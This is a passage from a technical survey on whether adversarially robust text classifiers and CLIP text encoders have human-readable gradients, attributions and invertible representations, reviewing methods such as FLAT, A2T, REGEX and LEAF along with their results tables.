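A theory of why robust image classifiers have readable gradients helps show what a version for text would need. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju assume that natural pictures form a thin surface, the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Small changes along the surface produce other natural pictures, such as one with a dog's head slightly turned, while changes away from it look like static.

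At a picture *x*, the gradient *g* of a class score *f* is the sum of a part along the surface and a part *g*_off at right angles to it. Suppose one adds random noise *u* of the same small variance σ² in every direction. To first order the score changes by *g*·*u*, and the average of its square is σ²‖*g*‖². If the noise is confined to directions off the surface, *u*_off, the average is σ²‖*g*_off‖². Dividing one by the other gives

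$$\lim_{\sigma\to0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\mathrm{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}=\frac{\lVert g_{\mathrm{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The left side measures how much of the model's sensitivity to noise comes from directions off the manifold, and the right side measures how much of the gradient points in those directions. If a model is far more robust off the manifold than on it, its gradient must therefore lie nearly along the manifold and resemble a change from one natural picture to another.

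Some natural changes to an image, such as a different lawn behind a dog, are irrelevant to its label. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the best possible classifier would ignore these changes, so its gradient would lie along a smaller "signal manifold" of changes that do affect the label. They hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie along this manifold.

Adversarial training resists perturbations in all directions, so it is not obvious why it should favour some of them. The explanation that Srinivas and colleagues offer is a difference in cost. A classifier needs sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, and loses accuracy if it gives this up. Sensitivity in other directions does nothing for its accuracy on natural pictures, so training can remove it for free. They have no rigorous proof of this, but their experiments with CIFAR-10 classifiers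 fit it and show three regimes:

- With weak robustness, the classifier is accurate but still sensitive to noise off the manifold, and its gradients look like noise.
- With "Bayes-aligned" robustness, named after the best possible classifier, sensitivity off the manifold has fallen below sensitivity along it. The classifier is still fairly accurate, and its gradients are at their most readable.
- With excessive robustness, the classifier also ignores changes along the manifold. Its accuracy drops steeply and its gradients become less readable.

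Srinivas and colleagues scored readability automatically, using LPIPS to compare each gradient with the direction of change that would make the picture more probable under an image generator.

The theorem is hard to apply to text mainly because it requires directions along the manifold. Real token sequences are isolated points in embedding space, so every small step away from one leads to something that is not a text. All of the gradient then counts as off the manifold, so the ratio equals 1 for any model with a nonzero gradient, and the theorem no longer distinguishes a robust model from a standard one.

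One could restate the theorem for text by treating the directions from a word to its possible replacements as the directions along the manifold, but only if the replacements were few. Sato and colleagues used 256-dimensional embeddings for sentiment classification, and the vectors of many thousands of words would normally span all 256 dimensions, leaving no direction off the manifold. The replacements could span a smaller space only if they were limited to words that fit the particular sentence. Even then, the theorem would hold only for vanishingly small changes, and real replacements are far enough away that the first-order estimate is unreliable.

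The division into signal and background may not suit language models. It makes sense for a sentiment classifier, because many words in a review have no bearing on its sentiment. But Srinivas and colleagues point out that with a large set of varied classes there may be no background left, in which case even the best classifier's gradient need not single out part of the input. A language model chooses the next token from tens of thousands, and almost any earlier word may affect the choice, so even an ideal model's gradients could be spread over the whole text.

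The argument about penalising sensitivity carries over best to text, because adversarial training in embedding space also penalises sensitivity in every direction, and a classifier needs it in only some. Text models can also become too robust. Replacing "good" with "bad" turns one natural sentence into another, so training a model to ignore the replacement makes it robust along the manifold of natural text. Such robustness may explain why accuracy on ordinary reviews fell after training with TextGrad, though Hou and colleagues did not test for it.

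### Four definitions and how to test them

The definition used for images does not transfer to text, so researchers have looked for other signs that a text model's gradients, or the searches guided by them, are meaningful to people.

| Definition | What one obtains from the model | What one would ask people |
|---|---|---|
| Word importance | A score for each word | Which words are the reasons for the label? |
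| Substitution | The top-scoring replacements for a word | Are they sensible, and would they change your own answer? |
| Recovery | A text found from a representation alone | Does it mean the same as the original? |
| Readable optimisation | A text found by maximising an output | Can you read it and say what output it should produce? |

The first-order estimate also gives a measure of word importance. Deleting a word is roughly like moving its embedding to zero, which changes the loss by about −*g*·*e*, so *g*·*e* can serve as the word's score, or attribution. For "good" in the invented example, the score is 1. This definition is the easiest to test because people can highlight important words themselves, but a single number discards the gradient's direction, which made the image result striking. The scores can also mislead. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes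 a sentiment classifier with deliberately altered gradients. On this classifier, HotFlip tried to replace all the very common words first, although other words mattered more to the predictions. The readability of attributions is therefore weak evidence about whether a model relies on readable features.

Substitution is closest to the original finding, because it keeps the direction of the gradient and turns it into something people can read. Sato and colleagues made an early attempt at this. They allowed perturbations only along directions that lead from a word to other real words:

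$$r=\sum_k \alpha_k d_k,\qquad d_k=\frac{e_k-e}{\lVert e_k-e\rVert}$$

The weight α_k is how far the input moves towards word *k*, and the loss rises with it at a rate of *g*·*d*_k. Because each direction has length 1, distant tokens lose their advantage. In the invented example, "fine" and the nonsense token would now tie at about 2.24. To save computation, Sato and colleagues also limited training to each word's ten nearest neighbours, which would exclude most of the remaining nonsense tokens.

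Their method proposed replacing "better" with "worse" in a positive review, and "practise" with "play" in a sentence with a grammatical error, where "play" was the right correction. With unrestricted perturbations, the closest match for "practise" was the misspelt "UNFORTUNETELY". The restriction did not reduce accuracy on film reviews, where the error rate was 6.08% with the restriction, 6.12% with unrestricted perturbations and 7.05% without adversarial training.

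These examples do not show that adversarial training made the gradients more meaningful, because the method restricts the directions to real words. Any gradient would yield a real word, and usually a related one if the candidates are near neighbours. For unrestricted perturbations, Sato and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for the closest match, so the two methods differed in how the words were chosen as well as in how the models were trained. A fair test would give a robust model and a standard model the same candidates and have people judge the top choices without knowing which model they came from, but Sato and colleagues did no human study.

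The judges would also need to say whether a replacement should change the answer. Sato and colleagues changed a classifier's label for a review from negative to positive by replacing "this" with "that". Ebrahimi and colleagues did the same with a scathing review by replacing "good" with "terrific". Both replacements are sensible words in a readable sentence, but they expose errors in the classifiers. Replacing "better" with "worse" is different because a person would change the label too.

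Recovery, the text version of representation inversion, measures how much of a hidden sentence can be reconstructed from its representation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recovered more of the original words from robust text encoders than from standard ones. Counting recovered words requires no human participants, but it favors encoders that store exact wording. An encoder that grouped sentences purely by meaning might return a good paraphrase and score badly, so people should judge the meaning as well. Gabrielli and colleagues instead train a language model so that its gradients identify the input tokens, which makes recovery a training goal rather than a side effect of robustness.

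The text equivalent of generating pictures with a robust classifier is optimising text and getting a readable result. Standard language models fail this test badly. Melamed and colleagues, in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), searched for prompts that have the same effect on a model as a natural prompt, and found strings that look garbled. They then replaced the tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the model's behaviour more in the garbled prompts than in the natural ones, so the model depends on tokens that make no sense to a reader, not just on a few recognisable words.

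A robust model would pass if the same search produced text that people could understand. The search must not include anything that would itself make the text readable, such as a fluency penalty like TextGrad's. Feather and colleagues made their metamers without a smoothness penalty for the same reason. Recovery and readable optimisation have an advantage over attributions and substitution lists because the experimenter can run the model on the text that the search finds and measure its actual effect, even if the first-order estimates used in the search were poor.

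## Word-importance explanations in adversarially trained text classifiers

Several groups have compared the word-importance scores, or attributions, of adversarially trained text classifiers with those of standard ones. Most report that adversarial training improves the scores, but they measure different kinds of improvement, and few asked people which words matter.

### Scoring the words of one review

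An invented classifier reads the review "a clever, funny film" and estimates the probability that it is positive. Either "clever" or "funny" is enough to convince it. For each of these two words, let *z* be 1 when the word's embedding is intact and 0 when it has shrunk to a vector of zeros. The classifier's output is

$$f=1-(1-z_{\text{clever}})(1-z_{\text{funny}})$$

Gradient saliency uses only the gradient at the unmodified review. It scores a word by either the size of its token gradient or the product *g*·*e*, which here is the rate at which *f* changes with that word's *z*. For "clever" this rate is 1 − *z*_funny, which is 0, and "funny" also scores 0. The two words that decide the label look irrelevant because a small change to one has no effect while the other is present.

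Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from an empty input, with every embedding at zero, to the actual review:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=e_i\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}f(\alpha e_1,\dots,\alpha e_n)\,d\alpha$$

At a fraction α of the way along the path, the rate for "clever" is 1 − α, which averages 0.5 over the whole path. "Funny" also scores 0.5, and "a" and "film" score 0.

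LIME scores words without using gradients. It deletes words at random, runs the classifier on each shortened text and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. Each word's weight in the formula is its score. Here the output is 0 when both words are missing and 1 otherwise. If every combination counts equally, the best fit again gives each word 0.5.

A word-importance explanation is stable if similar texts get similar scores, faithful if the scores reflect what the classifier uses, and plausible if people would pick the same words. A method that always chose the first word would be perfectly stable but usually neither faithful nor plausible. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a film review as positive because of the neutral word "cinema". A faithful explanation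 would highlight "cinema", which few people would choose. Only plausibility measures agreement with people, but a plausible explanation reveals nothing about the classifier unless it is also faithful.

### Stability when synonyms replace words

Chen and Ji tested stability with two attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. They ranked the words of each original text and its altered version by integrated gradients and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings order every pair of words the same way, −1 if they order every pair the opposite way, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

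They compared standard training, plain adversarial training and their own method, FLAT (feature-level adversarial training). Plain adversarial training adds the altered texts to the training data under their original labels. FLAT also learns an importance score φ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary, and penalises the classifier when a word *x*ᵢ and its replacement *x*ᵢ′ have different scores:

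$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x_i'}\big|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_i')\big|$$

The first term is the usual loss on original and altered texts, with a further term that encourages the classifier to rely on a few important words. The results for BERT under the TextFooler attack were:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under attack | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | standard | 4.7% | 0.35 |
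| | adversarial | 5.6% | 0.33 |
| | FLAT | 12.4% | 0.44 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | standard | 3.8% | 0.38 |
| | adversarial | 23.3% | 0.34 |
| | FLAT | 28.4% | 0.46 |
| AG (news topics) | standard | 11.8% | 0.39 |
| | adversarial | 30.7% | 0.25 |
| | FLAT | 32.3% | 0.45 |
| TREC (types of question) | standard | 37.6% | 0.44 |
| | adversarial | 40.0% | 0.52 |
| | FLAT | 55.0% | 0.58 |

On the news texts, plain adversarial training and FLAT made BERT about equally robust, but plain adversarial training made its explanations less stable, while FLAT made them more stable. Robust labels therefore don't guarantee stable explanations. Across four architectures, four datasets and two attacks, plain adversarial training raised Kendall's tau in 14 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 6. It usually raised tau for the older recurrent and convolutional networks, but for BERT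 and its successor DeBERTa it lowered tau in 9 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 4. Many of the differences are small, and the attacks probably produced different altered texts for each model, so the exact counts matter less than the lack of a consistent gain.

FLAT made explanations more stable in all 32 comparisons. It multiplies each word's embedding by the word's importance score, so a penalty that makes two words' scores similar acts almost directly on their attributions. The added stability is therefore not a side effect of robustness.

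A stable explanation can also be undesirable when an attack changes a sentence's meaning. In one of Chen and Ji's examples, TextFooler changed "jacquot's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot's tosca is a cure". An adversarially trained recurrent network still called the sentence positive, but its most important word changed from "treat" to "is". Chen and Ji correctly count this as inconsistent reasoning, but "cure" is a synonym of "treat" only in the medical sense, and a person might not give the two words equal weight in this sentence either.

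Adversarial training may make a classifier's overall representation of a text more stable even when it doesn't stabilize the classifier's word rankings. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) measured the distance between the vectors BERT uses to classify original texts and their adversarial versions. Adversarial training reduced the average distance for all six attacks they tried.

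### Faithfulness measured by deleting words

Yoo and Qi's training method, A2T ("attacking to training"), uses an attack that replaces words with close synonyms, starting with the words whose token gradients are largest. Yoo and Qi trained BERT and a later model of the same kind, RoBERTa, on the original texts plus adversarial versions of about a fifth of them. On IMDB reviews, this reduced the attack's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 93.97% to 94.49%.

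They then tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful. If *x*₍ₖ₎ is a text without its *k* most important words and *f* is the classifier's confidence in the label, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{mean}\big[f(x)-f(x_{(k)})\big]$$

Yoo and Qi set *K* to 10 and averaged over 1,000 texts per dataset. A high score means that deleting the supposedly important words sharply lowers the classifier's confidence.

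| Model | Training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | standard | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| | A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| | A2T-MLM | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 |
| | back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa | standard | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| | A2T | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

A2T raised the score in all six comparisons with standard training, but most of the gains were small, and Yoo and Qi give no error margins. A2T-MLM replaces words with ones suggested by a language model, which fit the context but may change the meaning. A2T-MLM lowered BERT's score on two of the three datasets, so any benefit depends on which changes the classifier learns to ignore.

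Other entries in the table cast doubt on the measure. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on all three datasets, yet deleting the ten words ranked most important hardly affected its confidence. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable. Back-translation, an ordinary way to get extra training texts by translating reviews into German and back, left BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes almost unchanged (85.65% against 85.40%), but the AOPC score fell from 33.43 to 0.39. Unless that figure is an error, something other than the quality of the explanations can greatly change the score.

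### What happens when words are missing

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, identify a likely cause. They used a related score, fidelity. Starting with the word that integrated gradients ranks highest, they replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown token until the classifier changed its answer. If this took *C*ₖ of the *N*ₖ tokens in text *k*, the fidelity over *K* texts is

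$$\mathrm{Fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}$$

In one of their examples, a classifier labeled the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with 99.1% confidence. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" reduced its confidence to a low of 71.7%, but masking two more words raised it to 94.8%. The explanation correctly identified the most influential words, but the text received the worst possible score because the label never changed.

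This can happen because a text full of masks is unlike anything in the training data. Crothers and colleagues represented each text by its average activations in the next-to-last layer. The more words they masked, the further these vectors moved from the centre of the original texts' vectors. For the short reviews in SST-2, masking two words was enough to move most vectors well outside the region occupied by the original texts. Training does not determine how a classifier should answer on such heavily masked texts, so two equally good classifiers may answer differently. On a dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa performed almost equally well, yet masking never changed BERT's answer for 9% of texts, compared with 86% for RoBERTa.

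In some tasks, deleting words should not change the classifier's answer. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic. A classifier that correctly keeps calling it inoffensive gets a low fidelity score. Crothers and colleagues point out that masking then amounts to a simple adversarial attack, and that classifiers robust to it score lower.

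AOPC has the same problem, as the invented review shows. Suppose a second classifier relies on "clever" alone. Deleting that word reduces its output from 1 to 0, so with *K* = 2 its AOPC is (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The first classifier needs only one of the two words, so its output stays at 1 after the first deletion and falls to 0 after the second, which gives (0 + 1)/3, or 0.33. The integrated gradients explanations are correct for both classifiers, but AOPC is half as high for the one that is harder to fool.

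Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers, one for each combination of two architectures, four datasets and four attacks, to test how adversarial training affects fidelity. They conclude that it has no consistent effect across datasets, but their results for ordinary texts are fairly consistent within each dataset. The fidelity score changed by at most 4 points out of 100 on film reviews and on tweets about climate change. On the two datasets of toxic comments, it rose for all 16 classifiers, in one case from 5.0 to 86.9.

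Those large rises in fidelity may only reflect that adversarial training made these classifiers more likely to label a text toxic when words are missing. A fidelity of 86.9 means that the predicted label changed after masking only 13% of the tokens on average. If most of the sampled comments were inoffensive, as in the full Wikipedia data, many of them must have been relabelled as toxic after losing a few words.

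Crothers and colleagues still recommend masking scores for comparing explanation methods on a single model, but not for comparing models. Their objection applies to the A2T results even though the standard and adversarially trained BERT share an architecture, because earlier work they cite found very different scores for models that differed only in their random starting weights. Averaging over many training runs would deal with these chance differences, but it would not help if adversarial training systematically changed how a classifier handles missing words.

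### Robustness combined with explanation-guided training

A comparison with randomly chosen words helps to meet the objection that a classifier may merely have become more sensitive to missing words. If it has, deleting random words should also have a larger effect. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) includes this comparison in its tests of a training method called REGEX.

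REGEX adds three components to standard BERT training. The first, virtual adversarial training, perturbs the embeddings in the direction that most changes the prediction and trains the classifier to keep its prediction stable. The second penalises large input gradients. The third, explanation-guided training, masks the 15% of tokens with the lowest integrated-gradients scores and trains the model's attention to match those scores on both the full and the masked text.

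Li and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Comprehensiveness is high if removing the highlighted words lowers the probability of the predicted label. Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words alone preserve that probability. Both run from 0 to 1. The table gives results for random words and for words chosen by DeepLift, an attribution method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input.

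| Dataset | Words chosen by | Sufficiency, standard → REGEX | Comprehensiveness, standard → REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | DeepLift | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.62 |
| | random choice | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.17 |
| SST | DeepLift | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| | random choice | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Amazon musical instruments | DeepLift | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| | random choice | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.16 |

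On the film reviews, the scores for random words hardly rose while those for DeepLift's words roughly doubled, so a general sensitivity to missing words cannot explain the gain. On the Amazon reviews, sufficiency rose over half as much for random words as for DeepLift's. Integrated gradients did worse on that dataset, where its sufficiency rose only a little more than that of random words and its comprehensiveness fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

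REGEX also trains directly on masked texts and on attributions, so its gains need not come from robustness. Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out, using only SST. These are the results with DeepLift, where F1 measures classification performance:

| Training | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 | 0.25 | 90.1 |
| Explanation-guided part only | 0.42 | 0.17 | 90.6 |
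| Both robustness parts only | 0.64 | 0.44 | 85.2 |
| All of REGEX | 0.71 | 0.52 | 89.7 |

The two robustness parts together account for most of the gain, although without the third part the classifier was less accurate and its accuracy varied more between runs. One of the two is a gradient penalty, not adversarial training, and it directly changes the quantity on which gradient-based attributions depend. The ablation did not test virtual adversarial training alone. Combined with explanation-guided training, it gave a sufficiency of 0.32, below that of standard training, and a comprehensiveness of 0.28. Li and colleagues suspect that the two robustness parts interact, and also mention random variation. The ablation therefore supports the pair of methods on one dataset but does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

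REGEX also made explanations more stable across training runs. Li and colleagues trained the same model from four random starting points and compared the quarter of tokens that each version ranked highest. For each of the six pairs of versions, they divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.36 with standard training and 0.49 with REGEX, compared with about 0.14 expected by chance. The overlap rose by a similar amount with RoBERTa-large. Li and colleagues did not repeat this test with parts of the method removed.

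### Agreement with the words people mark

None of the experiments so far systematically compared attributions with people's choices of important words. Li and colleagues show two randomly picked film reviews in which REGEX highlights words such as "wonderful" and "excellent". They find these highlights intuitive but ran no human study.

Other work on plausibility concerns attention, the mechanism by which a network decides how much each word contributes to its summary of a text. In the recurrent networks that Kitada and Iyatomi (2020) used in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, each word has a score *ã*ₜ. The network converts the scores into positive weights *a*ₜ that add up to 1, and uses them to average its hidden states *h*ₜ:

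$$a=\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde a),\qquad h=\sum_t a_t h_t$$

Researchers often read attention weights as word importance. In a form of latent adversarial training, Kitada and Iyatomi perturbed the attention scores with the same single gradient step that Miyato and colleagues had applied to word embeddings. A second version, Attention iAT, builds the perturbation from the differences between words' attention scores, which encourages the network to distinguish important words from the rest.

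On SST, the correlation between attention weights and gradient saliency was 0.652 with standard training, 0.852 with adversarial training of attention and 0.876 with Attention iAT. Training with random perturbations of the attention scores gave a correlation of only 0.531, so the gain depended on the adversarial direction of the perturbations, as in the metamer experiments with speech networks. Adversarial training of the word embeddings left the correlation almost unchanged from standard training, at 0.647. Attention iAT had the highest correlation on all ten datasets, which also covered question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

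Kitada and Iyatomi argue that adversarial training makes attention easier for people to interpret, citing reports that adversarially trained networks learn human-like features. But the correlation is between attention and gradient saliency, which are both computed from the same network. If gradient saliency misses the decisive words, as it did for "clever" and "funny", attention that agrees with it misses them too. Kitada and Iyatomi also did not attack the texts, so their only evidence of robustness is that accuracy stayed nearly constant as they increased the perturbation of attention during training.

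In *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) compared attention weights with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for a label. They report stronger agreement than with earlier adversarial training methods. Their method perturbs attention to change the prediction as much as possible, whatever the correct label, so it can also learn from unlabelled texts, and some of the gain could come from this extra data. Because the training acts directly on attention weights, the result may not hold for importance scores based on gradients, or for classifiers trained to withstand altered words.

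Of the three properties, stability has the best support, but only for methods that add something to plain adversarial training. The evidence on faithfulness is promising for REGEX on film reviews and otherwise hard to interpret, and the evidence on plausibility comes from one method for training attention. All the classifiers tested were of modest size, the largest being RoBERTa-large, and Li and colleagues left models such as GPT-3 to future work. Annotators have already marked words in several datasets, so researchers could test plausibility directly by comparing these words with the attributions of standard and adversarially trained versions of the same classifier.

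## Recovering a sentence from a robust text encoder

Unlike word-importance scores, representation inversion can show which other texts a model treats as equivalent to a given one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied it to CLIP's text encoder. They first made the encoder robust to character changes with LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), then tried to recover captions from their vectors alone.

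### Training against one changed character

LEAF adapts FARE, the training method for robust image encoders, to text. Its objective, TextFARE, is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\;\max_{S_i'\in N_k(S_i)}\big\lVert f_t(S_i')-f_t^{\mathrm{orig}}(S_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here *f*ₜ is the text encoder being trained, with weights θ, and the superscript "orig" again marks the frozen original. The set *N*ₖ(*S*) contains the allowed texts within *k* character changes of the sentence *S*. Abad Rocamora and colleagues set *k* to 1. As with FARE, the new encoder can replace the old one in a larger system, such as an image generator.

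For the inner maximisation, LEAF replaces projected gradient descent with a two-step search:

1. Pick ρ random positions in the sentence, each either a character or a gap between characters. Put a space at each one in turn, embed the ρ resulting sentences and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Try ρ random characters at that position and keep the one with the highest loss.

With ρ = 50, this takes 100 evaluations per sentence, whatever its length, and no gradients. Charmer, an older attack, tests more variants the longer the sentence is. In its stronger setting, it took 118 seconds to attack 128 sentences, while LEAF took 3.2 seconds. After one pass of training on a small CLIP model, the two attacks produced almost equally robust encoders.

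To prevent edits from introducing new English words, LEAF accepts an edit only if the new sentence contains fewer English words than the old one. Every training edit therefore has to turn an English word into a non-word, as when "grizzly" becomes "!rizzly". When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained without this rule, the vectors of captions for ten ImageNet classes moved closer together, which fits the loss of accuracy on images that this training caused.

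In the robustness test, CLIP sorted AG-News texts by topic, comparing each text's vector with those of pictures that stand for the topics. The Charmer attack changed one character per text, without the English-word rule. For ViT-L/14 with a robust image encoder, accuracy under attack rose from 44.5% to 63.2%, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. Accuracy under attack also rose for the larger models, from 37.5% to 53.3% for ViT-H/14 and from 32.9% to 46.3% for ViT-g/14.

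Much of this gain does not require searching for harmful edits. Training on random typos (ρ = 1) raised ViT-L/14's accuracy under attack to 54.4%, accounting for more than half of the total improvement.

The training changed the vectors of altered texts far more than those of unaltered ones. On news texts, a one-character attack moved the standard ViT-L/14's vector by a squared distance of 58.4. The robust encoder's vector for the altered text was 23.6 from the standard encoder's vector for the unaltered text. For unaltered texts, the two encoders' vectors were 6.8 apart.

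### Searching for the caption

For the inversion test, Abad Rocamora and colleagues took 100 random MS-COCO captions, embedded each one and looked for a text *S*′ whose vector points in the same direction:

$$\max_{S'}\;\cos\big(f_t(S'),\,f_t(S)\big)$$

The search method comes from Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, who used it to find texts that match a picture. It keeps a list of adjustable vectors, one per token, and works as follows:

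1. Start each vector at the embedding of a random token.
2. Replace every vector with the nearest real token embedding, and run the encoder on the resulting text.
3. Compute the gradient of the similarity with respect to these real embeddings.
4. Apply the resulting step to the adjustable vectors, not to the real embeddings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, here 3,000 times, and output the nearest real tokens.

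Step 4 lets small updates add up. Suppose that two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line and that the gradient at 0 moves the vector by 0.1 towards 1. The search keeps the vector's exact position, 0.1 and then 0.2, so after six updates the nearest token is the one at 1. If it moved the vector back to the nearest token after every update, the vector would stay at 0. The search therefore depends on token gradients pointing towards useful replacements, and it has no penalty for unreadable text.

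In the table, word recall and token recall are the percentages of the caption's words or tokens that appear anywhere in the reconstruction. BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, also measures whether they are in the right order.

| Model | Text encoder | Cosine similarity | Word recall | Token recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | standard | 0.89 | 34.4% | 38.9% | 8.3 |
| | robust | 0.95 | 46.4% | 52.0% | 12.2 |
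| ViT-H/14 | standard | 0.86 | 33.5% | 34.1% | 8.9 |
| | robust | 0.93 | 49.0% | 50.3% | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | standard | 0.94 | 43.7% | 48.1% | 5.6 |
| | robust | 0.96 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 12.2 |

The robust encoder did better on every measure at every size. One of the randomly chosen examples for ViT-g/14 is the caption "A cat in between two cars in a parking lot." The search recovered "cat sitting through parked parking lot ?) alongside two two cars" from the standard encoder and "cat sits in an parking lot between two cars either )." from the robust one. The first contains five of the caption's eight different words and the second contains seven. The second also correctly puts the cat between the cars, though neither reads like a sentence a person would write.

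No participants rated the reconstructions, so the evidence of human alignment is that the robust encoder recovered more of the words a person wrote. Standard encoders also return meaningful words. When Wen and colleagues used standard CLIP models to match texts to pictures, the texts mixed gibberish with apt words, such as "campfire" for a picture that included a campfire.

### Easier search or better representation

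The original caption has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so on average all of these searches stopped short of the best answer. The standard ViT-L/14 text encoder's reconstructions reached a similarity of only 0.89. They may be poor because the search failed, so they do not show that the encoder confuses gibberish with captions. In Croce and colleagues' image inversions, noise matched the target vectors almost perfectly, which shows that standard CLIP did confuse noise with photographs.

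The robust encoder's higher recall could therefore have two sources. Its gradients may lead the search closer to the target, or the texts recovered from it may resemble the caption more even at the same distance from the target. Only the second would mean that the encoder's similarity between texts is closer to human judgment. The first would be evidence that adversarial training makes token gradients more accurate.

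The higher similarity might also come from LEAF's training, which teaches the encoder to give a sentence with a stray character nearly the same vector as the clean sentence. Junk left in a reconstruction may then lower the similarity less, even if the rest of the text is no better.

Some of the results suggest that easier search does not fully explain the gains. In ViT-g/14, similarity rose only from 0.94 to 0.96, yet word recall rose by 11 points and BLEU more than doubled. The robust ViT-H/14 also had higher word recall than the standard ViT-g/14 (49.0% against 43.7%), despite slightly lower similarity (0.93 against 0.94). But the two networks have different vector spaces, so their similarity scores may not be comparable. Among the standard encoders, ViT-g/14 had the highest similarity and the lowest BLEU.

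A proper control would use a standard and a robust encoder of the same size and compare reconstructions that are equally close to the target. This could be done by saving the texts from every stage of both searches and giving the standard encoder's search more steps and restarts until it gets as close as the robust one's. Because the two encoders may use different scales, it would be safer to measure closeness by rank, meaning the number of other real captions that lie nearer to the target than the reconstruction does. If the robust encoder's texts still contained more of the caption at equal rank, easier search could not explain the difference.

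Another control would avoid the search by having both encoders rank the same candidates for each caption, including paraphrases, sentences with swapped words and gibberish from earlier searches. People would judge which candidates are closest in meaning. This is the text version of the two-alternative forced choice that Croce and colleagues used for images. Adding an encoder trained on random typos would show whether any advantage depends on training with adversarial edits. It did in the speech networks, but here random typos already account for much of the robustness.

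A trained inverter, a separate network that learns to turn vectors back into text, could measure how much of a caption the vector contains without using the encoder's gradients. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Morris and colleagues that achieved 92% recovery on 32-token texts from a standard encoder based on the language model T5. Their method, Vec2Text, embeds its current guess, compares the result with the target vector and corrects the text, over several rounds (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025). That result comes from a T5 encoder rather than CLIP, but it suggests that a word recall of 34% may reflect the weakness of gradient search more than information lost from the vector.

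One could train such an inverter separately for the standard and the robust encoder and compare the inverters' recall. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) offers a correction model that needs no access to the encoder under attack, so the same model could be used for both encoders. However, a trained inverter also learns what ordinary sentences look like, so its output would tend to be readable even if the encoder gave some unreadable text the same vector. It could therefore replace the gradient search for measuring information, but not for testing which texts the encoder gives the same vector.

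### Lost word order

The low BLEU scores mean that the reconstructions mostly lose word order, which can change the meaning. One caption describes a clean kitchen with white windows, but the reconstructions from both ViT-g/14 encoders describe a white kitchen. Word recall still counts "white" as recovered in both.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the cause is CLIP's known tendency to treat a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring their order. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that this is only partly true. They tested a standard CLIP on pictures of two coloured shapes, each with a correct caption and one in which the colours were swapped. CLIP matched the picture to the correct caption 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. But when they trained a linear classifier on the caption's vector alone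 to name the colour of one of the objects, it was right almost every time on new combinations, against 12% by chance. As a check, they trained a text encoder only to register which colours were present, and a linear classifier on its vectors still reached 85%. The main evidence that CLIP's vectors record which colour belongs to which object is therefore the gap between 85% and nearly 100%.

A vector can encode word order even if a search based on cosine similarity fails to recover it. In an invented example, a caption has the vector (10, 1), and the same caption with two words swapped has the vector (10, −1). The sign of the second number distinguishes them, but their cosine similarity is 0.98, so a search that stops at 0.95 could accept either order. The low BLEU scores could therefore occur even if the text encoder represents word order, and a different search might recover more of it.

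### Follow-ups on other text encoders

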